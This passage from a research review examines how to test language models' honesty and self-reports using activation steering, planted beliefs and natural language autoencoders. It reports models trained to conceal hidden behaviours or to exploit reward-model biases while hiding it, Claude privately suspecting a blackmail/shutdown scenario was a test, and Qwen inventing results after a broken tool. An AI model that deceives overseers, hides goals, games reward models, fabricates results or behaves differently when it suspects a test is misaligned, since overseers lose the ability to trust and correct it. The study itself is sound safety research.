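Several groups have tried to raise MASK scores by editing activations. Ren and colleagues trained small additional weights to move Llama 2's activations toward those it produced when told to be honest. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Simply instructing the models to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively.

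*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spreads a steering vector over many layers, with the strongest edits near the middle. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8% to 38.0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering a single layer lowered the score from 27.0% to 24.4%, while spreading the edit raised it to 33.9%.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, achieved a larger gain with an edit that acts only on some tokens. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. A classifier trained on the two sets of activations supplied an honesty direction v of length 1 and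 a boundary m. For each token, the researchers measured how far the activation h lay along this direction, ρ = h · v, and edited it only if it fell short of the boundary:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m

h′ = h otherwise

If m is 2 and the target s is 5, a token at 1 moves to 5 and a token at 3 stays at 3.

This edit raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. Activations on ordinary questions often fell below the boundary too, so the edit also changed tokens unrelated to lying. A gentler version, which moved each token's activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, scored 75.5% on MASK and 78.9% on MMLU.

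A higher score doesn't always mean more honest answers. MASK doesn't count a model as lying when its neutral answers are inconsistent, so an edit that damaged the model's knowledge could raise its score. The gentler version did little such damage, so this can't explain most of its gain. More evasion could also raise the score, because Ren and colleagues' main score is the share of examples without a lie. A model that lies on 30 of 100 examples, evades 20 and tells the truth on 50 scores 70%. Turning 20 of the lies into evasions would raise its score to 90% without adding any honest answers.

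The edit may also have made the model more inclined to confess. In every scenario used to build the vector, the model had done something wrong, so honesty always meant admitting it. Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 80% with the gentler edit and to 95% with the stronger one. Impostors would lose whether they were honest or confessed to everything, and the stronger edit may just have made them play worse. One control would be to accuse a steered model of a mistake it hadn't made, which an honest model would deny.

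Planting a false belief would provide a stricter test. MASK's examples concern facts that capable models mostly get right, so an edit that pushed a model toward true answers would look much like one that made it honest. The two would differ in a model that believed 450°F and had an incentive to say 300°F:

| What the edit changes | Answer under pressure | Answer without pressure | Temperature in oven software |
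|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Belief, back to the real fact | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| Only the style | 300°F, in franker words | 450°F | 450°F |

A successful honesty edit would therefore make this model's advertisements less misleading about its beliefs, but they would still state the wrong temperature.

### Models trained to hide something

Developers can also plant dishonesty in a model to test tools that look for lies. AuditBench, a 2026 test suite by Sheshadri and colleagues, consists of models finetuned to have a hidden behavior and not to confess it. An AI agent, the investigator, tries to discover the behavior, and the developers can grade its answer because they know what they trained. Herbster and colleagues report that on two groups of these models, the investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the suite's original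 honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% with their own edits.

A lie detector can score well on such models by detecting traces of the training that produced them. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) finetuned one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly. But finetuning left an almost equally detectable trace whatever the data contained, though this trace was largely separate from the one linked to wrong answers. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probes performed near chance.

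Zolfaghari calls these models' behavior "synthetic dishonesty" because nobody showed that the models still represented the right answers, so some may have been making honest errors. In the cake experiment, training both copies on the same kinds of documents would help control for traces of finetuning. A lie detector should respond when either copy answers 300°F, but not when the second copy honestly answers 450°F.

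Marks and colleagues planted a more elaborate secret in 2025, using a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

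### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to read this secret from the model's activations. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

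FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. But the NLA started as a copy of the model trained on the invented study, so the verbalizer could have drawn on that training instead of finding the study in the activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an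 ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this. If its output still mentioned reward-model biases, they would be coming from the verbalizer's own training.

The researchers also used an NLA to look for beliefs that Claude Opus 4.6 held but didn't state. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Claude's written reasoning in one run never suggested that the situation was a test, but an NLA description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic reports signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test, even though Claude never mentioned being tested there. It reports the same signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

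Each percentage is the share of transcripts in which the description of at least one of 50 sampled tokens suggested that the model was aware of being tested. It doesn't measure how strongly the model believed this. The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where Claude stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Even descriptions of tokens next to such statements didn't mention a test.

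### Did Claude believe it was being tested?

Nobody could directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change that belief. They made a steering vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control. In all six evaluations they tried, steering toward awareness of testing raised the rate at which the NLA indicated awareness, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic also generally lowered the rate, although several of the differences were within the noise.

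Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that none of these checks shows that this state is a belief about being tested, because a state that represented artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. The steering result has a further weakness because the vector came from text about testing, so a verbalizer that only detected that topic would pass.

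In another experiment, the researchers used the reconstructor to plant a state described in English. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took NLA descriptions of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activations at one token. This made odd answers much more common, and it worked better than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have done more than promote a word. But Šekrst and Geld note that a changed instruction might produce the same response without any change in belief.

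### How planted states can test an NLA

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B and checked whether natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions mentioned them. They left out "xylophones" because its vector didn't make Qwen write about xylophones, so a miss wouldn't have been evidence against the NLA. They trained the NLA on layer 24, but it described concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. An NLA can therefore miss a state that is easier to read at another layer. Training the NLA's verbalizer to make fewer false claims made its descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to injected concepts.

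They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Their grader wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions of transcripts without invented results, so such phrases are useful evidence that the model represented the result as made up.

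Detecting a belief also requires the details to be right, and NLAs are weaker there. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one NLA's reconstructor to compare descriptions of an activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is within two standard errors of the 50% expected by chance (the standard error was 6.7 points). More training may not fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions better at predicting behavior but added more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

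An NLA might therefore detect that a model is thinking about baking temperatures but fail to distinguish 450°F from 350°F. Planting each claim in a separate copy of the model and asking both copies the same question would measure this directly.

The same approach could test whether an NLA detects a model's belief that it is being tested. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents in which requests from a certain company are always tests, and another on documents in which they never are. Both sets should mention testing equally often. After confirming the beliefs through the copies' behavior, the experimenter would show both the same ordinary-looking request from that company. An NLA trained on the original model should indicate that the model believes it is being tested only for the first copy. If the NLA instead responds to artificial-looking prompts or to the topic of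 testing, it should treat the two copies alike.

She could then give the first copy a reason to deny that it was being tested. If it denied this even when she removed the incentive, MASK would classify the denial as an honest mistake. But if an NLA still indicated that the copy believed it was being tested, that would be evidence that it was lying. Failing to detect the belief would be harder to interpret, since the belief might lie outside the J-space, the small part of the activations that a model can readily put into words.

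## Do edited states resemble natural ones?

A lie detector that works on a planted belief may fail on a belief the model picked up in ordinary training. Similarly, if an edit produces activations that the model never reaches on ordinary text, called off-distribution activations, the model's reports on them may not be evidence of how it reports on ordinary states. Lindsey lists this among the limits of concept injection, which puts a model in a setting unlike training or normal use.

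The test necessarily makes the model's state somewhat unnatural. A model's weights and the text it has read determine its activations, so an outsider might guess any natural state from the text. An activation edit prevents this guessing by planting a state that the text doesn't reveal, but that state also doesn't fit what the model has read. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) avoids the mismatch because the finetuned model computes the planted state from the text without an activation edit, but it changes the model that the experimenter wanted to study.

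### Misleading in both directions

A model may report an edit only because the edit makes its activations unusual. An anomaly detector of the kind Lindsey suggested would let the model report many injections correctly, but would not help it report its everyday beliefs, which produce no anomaly. If the model relies on such a detector, a high detection rate is poor evidence that its everyday reports are accurate.

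A model may also fail to report a planted state even though it could report the natural version. The toy steering vector for bread, v = (2, −1, 0), leaves the third number of an activation unchanged. If the components that form a report depend mainly on that number, the edit would have little effect on the report, even though a real text about bread might change it.

### How far is an edited activation from a typical one?

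The simplest measure of an edit's size is the norm ratio, ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖, which compares the length of the edited activation with the original's. Another measure is the distance to the nearest activation recorded on a natural text. A third takes each number's distance from its average μ, in units of its usual spread σ, and combines them:

distance = √( Σ ((h′ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

In the toy example, the two bread texts and the two other texts have an average activation of (2, 1.5, 4) and standard deviations of about (1.22, 0.87, 0.71). The measures then give:

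| Activation | Length | Norm ratio | Distance to nearest recorded text | Standardised distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited sentence (0.5, 2, 3) | 3.64 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| Edit at α = 1 (2.5, 1, 3) | 4.03 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Edit at α = 2 (4.5, 0, 3) | 5.41 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 3.03 |
| The four recorded texts | 4.24 to 5.48 | – | – | 1.00 to 2.24 |

The state produced by the stronger edit has a length typical of the recorded texts, and it lies closer to one of them than the unedited sentence does. It looks unusual only on the last measure, mainly because its first number is higher and its second lower than in any recorded text. Four texts are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows why a norm ratio alone is not enough.

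Edits in self-report experiments vary widely in size. Kumaran and colleagues' weaker confidence edit was 6% as long as the activation it changed, and it stayed within the natural range. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the edits that OLMo 3 32B located were four times as long as a typical activation.

Even a modest edit can produce an unnatural combination of values. Grant and colleagues give the example of natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, although each number is normal by itself. They also examined three common editing methods, including difference-in-means vectors. With each method, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

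An edited state can differ from natural ones without changing what the model computes, for example if later layers multiply the changed numbers by zero. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how an edit can produce the expected answer through a silent pathway. Imagine a network with three units. The first copies the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero. The third also copies the input, and the network's output is

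output = 2 × second unit + third unit

An input of 1 sets the units to (1, 0, 1) and gives an output of 1, while an input of 3 sets them to (3, 0, 3) and gives an output of 3. An experimenter patches activations from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 + 1 = 3.

The output changed exactly as if this direction stored the input, even though nothing reads the first unit, and the second unit, which produced the change, does nothing on natural inputs. The size of the edit doesn't reveal the problem, since its length is 1.41 and the two natural states are 2.83 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a learned patch of this kind is never longer than the natural difference it comes from.

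Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation, then patching again. In this example, only the second unit remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears, which shows that it was an illusion. Copying the entire state also avoids the problem, because (3, 0, 3) leaves the second unit at zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language model that had to choose between two names. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that an effect is illusory.

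Grant and colleagues showed that a difference-in-means vector can cause the same problem. Their small network sorts activations of four numbers into class A or class B. One of its units computes

max(0, first + second − third − fourth)

Natural class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the unit outputs zero for both. Class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the vector from the class B mean to the class A mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network answers "A" only because of that output. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also produces "A", but through a unit that natural class A inputs use, so the two cases can't be distinguished by their answers alone.

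One proposed safeguard is to move an edited activation to the nearest point between natural ones. In the first case this removes the effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural part of the edit. But the second edited activation, which had worked through a natural route, moves to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and loses its effect too. The safeguard can therefore also discard good evidence.

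An edit may also look harmless in one context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues extended their network so that the edited activation produced the intended class in some contexts but, in others, a third class that would not normally occur there. An experimenter who uses unrelated questions to check an edit for side effects should therefore ask them in the same conversation as the self-report question, because a short, separate prompt might not reveal the problem.

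### Looking for hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason. So Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then made about 1.4 million edits meant to change an answer, for instance from "he" to "she", and recomputed each result with the pathways switched off. If the answer flipped back, the edit had depended on the hidden pathways.

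An edit's distance from natural activations was a poor indicator that its success depended on a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified such successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that these edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the edits that produced genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

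They had more success with a test on later layers. They held each unit in those layers within the range it shows on natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

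In models without added pathways, standard edits, including difference-in-means vectors, rarely seemed to depend on unusual activity. The test found such dependence in at most 0.8% of successful edits. This gives some reassurance about steering, but the test had detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. The tasks also involved grammar, pronouns and names, not self-reports.

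Optimised edits carry more risk of producing unnatural states. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the desired answer on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes went through the hidden pathways that pushed units out of range. The model they tested already contained these pathways, and unmodified models may have few like them. Even so, optimised vectors, such as the one Bozoukov and colleagues used to make a model describe itself as risk-seeking, need closer checking than vectors made from averages.

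Liu and Chen's test would be hard to apply to injected thoughts because it needs unedited runs in which the model gives the same answer. Gemma gives some answers a high confidence rating without any edit, so experimenters can see which internal activity normally accompanies a high rating. But Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect an injected thought on control trials, so there is no unedited "yes" to compare with.

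### Planting and verifying with the same direction

An experimenter who plants a belief by adding a vector and then confirms it with a probe along the same vector has confirmed only her arithmetic. If v is both the steering vector and the probe's weights, the probe's score is

v · (h + αv) = v · h + α‖v‖²

so it must rise by α‖v‖². In the toy example ‖v‖² is 5, which is why the probe's score rose from −1 to 4 and then to 9. It would have risen just as much if no later layer had used v.

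This mistake is easy to make because the directions that detect truth well can also change what a model judges to be true. The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes work by Marks and colleagues on a probe built from the difference between average activations on true and false statements. Shifting activations along the probe's direction changed which statements the model judged true.

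Training a second probe on different texts only partly solves the problem. Adding αv changes the probe's score by α(w · v), where w is the probe's weight vector, so if w and v point in similar directions, much of the rise still comes directly from the addition. Applying the probe at a later layer doesn't solve this, because the planted vector usually persists in the residual stream. The experimenter can subtract αv before applying the probe, or read a later token to which she added nothing, where any signal must have come through the model's own processing.

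Independent probes can still share a flaw. If both sets of training texts state truths more plainly than falsehoods, both probes may detect plain style rather than truth. Behavior provides a check further removed from the probes. For example, a planted belief about ovens may change the software a model writes. Even this check becomes circular if training rewarded the behavior being tested, as it did in Sutradhar and Roger's work.

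### What else changes when a belief is planted

Planting one belief should change some others. After Slocum and colleagues planted a false law of gravity, the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars also changed. Changes with no logical connection to the planted claim are a bigger problem for self-report tests. If a model becomes more likely to accept strange claims in general, it might accept that its beliefs had been altered without having detected the change.

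Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a change of this kind after SDF and called it reality drift. They asked models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" about names unrelated to the training documents, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3%. After the model was trained on documents describing an AI model's unusual habits, these chances rose to 55% and 53%.

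The same training weakened the models' preferences. The researchers asked them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and scored each pair as |2P − 1|, where P is the estimated probability of choosing the first item. A model that chose it 90% of the time would score 0.8, and one that chose at random would score zero. The table multiplies these scores by 100:

| Model | Gap in belief between real and made-up names (points) | Strength of preferences |
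|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B after SDF | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B after grafted SDF | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B after SDF | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B after grafted SDF | 66.1 | 73.3 |

Weak preferences would also complicate the honesty test that crosses a planted belief with an incentive to lie. A model that no longer strongly prefers one outcome to the other might tell the truth because the incentive has little effect on it.

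In the grafted versions, the researchers finetuned the base model instead of the assistant, then added the weight changes to the assistant. This preserved much more of the original model than ordinary SDF did, but the false belief can be weaker. For five false facts in Qwen3-14B, belief reached 82 out of 100 with grafting and 93 with ordinary SDF. Nutter and colleagues also compared grafting with an earlier stage of ordinary SDF that had planted the facts about as strongly, and grafting still did less damage.

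The drift seems to come mostly from training a finished assistant on documents, rather than from holding an invented belief. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents and only then taught it to be an assistant. The resulting model believed in the names from the documents, but its belief in unrelated made-up names was only 5 points higher than a control model's.

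Sutradhar and Roger found a smaller loss in models that each learned one false fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between real and invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after ordinary SDF, and to 0.842 in the prompt-conditioned model. Almost all of the loss after ordinary SDF came from believing in invented names, whose average probability of being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Nutter and colleagues' linear probes on Qwen3-14B also showed a smaller gap, but mainly because the probability for real names fell from 76% to 60%. The probability for invented names rose only from 45% to 50%.

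Checking a few unrelated facts may not reveal this damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that control beliefs in Llama 3 8B stayed largely stable after SDF. But a model may retain its knowledge of familiar things and still become too ready to treat unfamiliar ones as real, so experimenters should also ask about invented names.

Synthetic document finetuning can have other side effects. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that gpt-oss-120b failed to stop properly in 2% to 10% of replies and continued with random tokens or text resembling a training document. Kimi K2.5 hardly ever did this. Some of their models also scored lower on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. The documents can also teach unintended content. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic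 data.

Reducing side effects can also make a planted belief show up less in the model's behavior. Højmark and Scheurer's models could recall the planted information when asked but didn't use it in tasks, so the researchers dropped the tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages too. In Nutter and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-14B, the tag cut belief in unrelated made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7% but also lowered the score for the intended behavior by 12.8 points.

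A planted belief may also be active when it is irrelevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained by SDF, and found readable traces of the training subject even in activations on unrelated text. An ordinary belief about baking presumably doesn't leave traces while a model reads about tax law. If an experimenter changed one of ten beliefs and asked the model which had changed, it might pick the right one only because that belief's subject was always slightly active. The experimenter could control for this by also training the model on an equal number of documents that state one of the other nine facts correctly.

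### Checks and their limits

| Check | What it helps to rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of matched length | Any disturbance of that size would produce the report | A random vector may barely affect later layers |
| Dose–response curve | The report appears only at extreme strengths | Ordinary steering also has graded effects |
| State copied from a natural prompt | The edited position holds values the model never produces | The state may clash with the surrounding text or carry other content |
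| Independent probe | The probe detects only the vector that the experimenter added | Both directions may reflect the same confound |
| Agreement across planting methods | The report comes from a flaw peculiar to one method | The methods may share a flaw |

Random vectors are a weak control because activations have so many dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√d. With 5,000 dimensions that is 0.014, so a random vector hardly moves the activation along any direction that later layers use. The difference between two unrelated natural activations, scaled to the same length, would be a stronger control.

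A dose–response curve is most useful when it covers behavior as well as self-reports. If stated confidence and the decision to abstain both start to shift at small doses, within the natural range, the same state may be driving them. A report that first appears just below the dose at which the model's output turns to nonsense is more likely to be a reaction to damage. But a real reporting mechanism could also have a threshold, so a sudden jump doesn't prove that the report is an artifact.

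When an experimenter can copy a whole activation and compare donors, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their swaps, copying gives the most natural edited state. Even then, the copied activation and the recipient's question might never occur together without the edit.

Agreement between methods is valuable because they fail in different ways. SDF can make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, but it leaves no momentary disturbance for the model to detect. A steering vector disturbs activations but leaves the weights intact. An experimenter could plant the same belief with each method and compare the models' reports. If only one model reported the belief, she would first have to check whether the others held it. AlphaEdit, for example, mostly failed to plant beliefs that models applied in new settings, so a model that didn't report the belief after such an edit could be correct.

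### Can an artificial test prove that a capacity exists?

Lindsey argues that concept injection is valuable despite being unnatural, because it establishes a causal link between a model's internal states and its reports. On this view, one well-controlled success is enough to show that a model can report a state, even if failures are common. However, such a success doesn't show how often the model would report states that arise naturally.

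But if the alarm was reacting to the propellant in the can, the test doesn't show even that. Similarly, an edit shows that a model can report its ordinary states only if it produces the report through a route that natural states can also use. Liu and Chen note that a hidden pathway may not matter if the claim is only that an edit is enough to control behavior. It matters a great deal for the claim that a model can observe its normal states.

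In Gemma 3 27B, some of the gates and evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues linked to detecting edits are also active on ordinary text, so detection doesn't depend entirely on units that are otherwise silent. This makes it less likely that detection uses a pathway that is dormant without an edit, but it doesn't show that these components help Gemma report its state when nobody has edited it.

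Even if injection experiments prove that a model can report on its internal states, they don't show how reliably it does so in ordinary use. Opus 4.1's reports could be less accurate for natural states than for injected concepts, because a strong injection is unusually easy to notice. They could also be more accurate, because natural states come in a form that later layers have learned to use.

Measuring how reliable self-reports are in ordinary use would require a sample of natural states that the experimenter can identify without asking the model. Confidence is the most practical state to start with because it varies from question to question, models can rate it without any edit, and researchers can copy a high-confidence or low-confidence state from one question to another. Injected thoughts have no such natural sample because nobody injects them in ordinary use.
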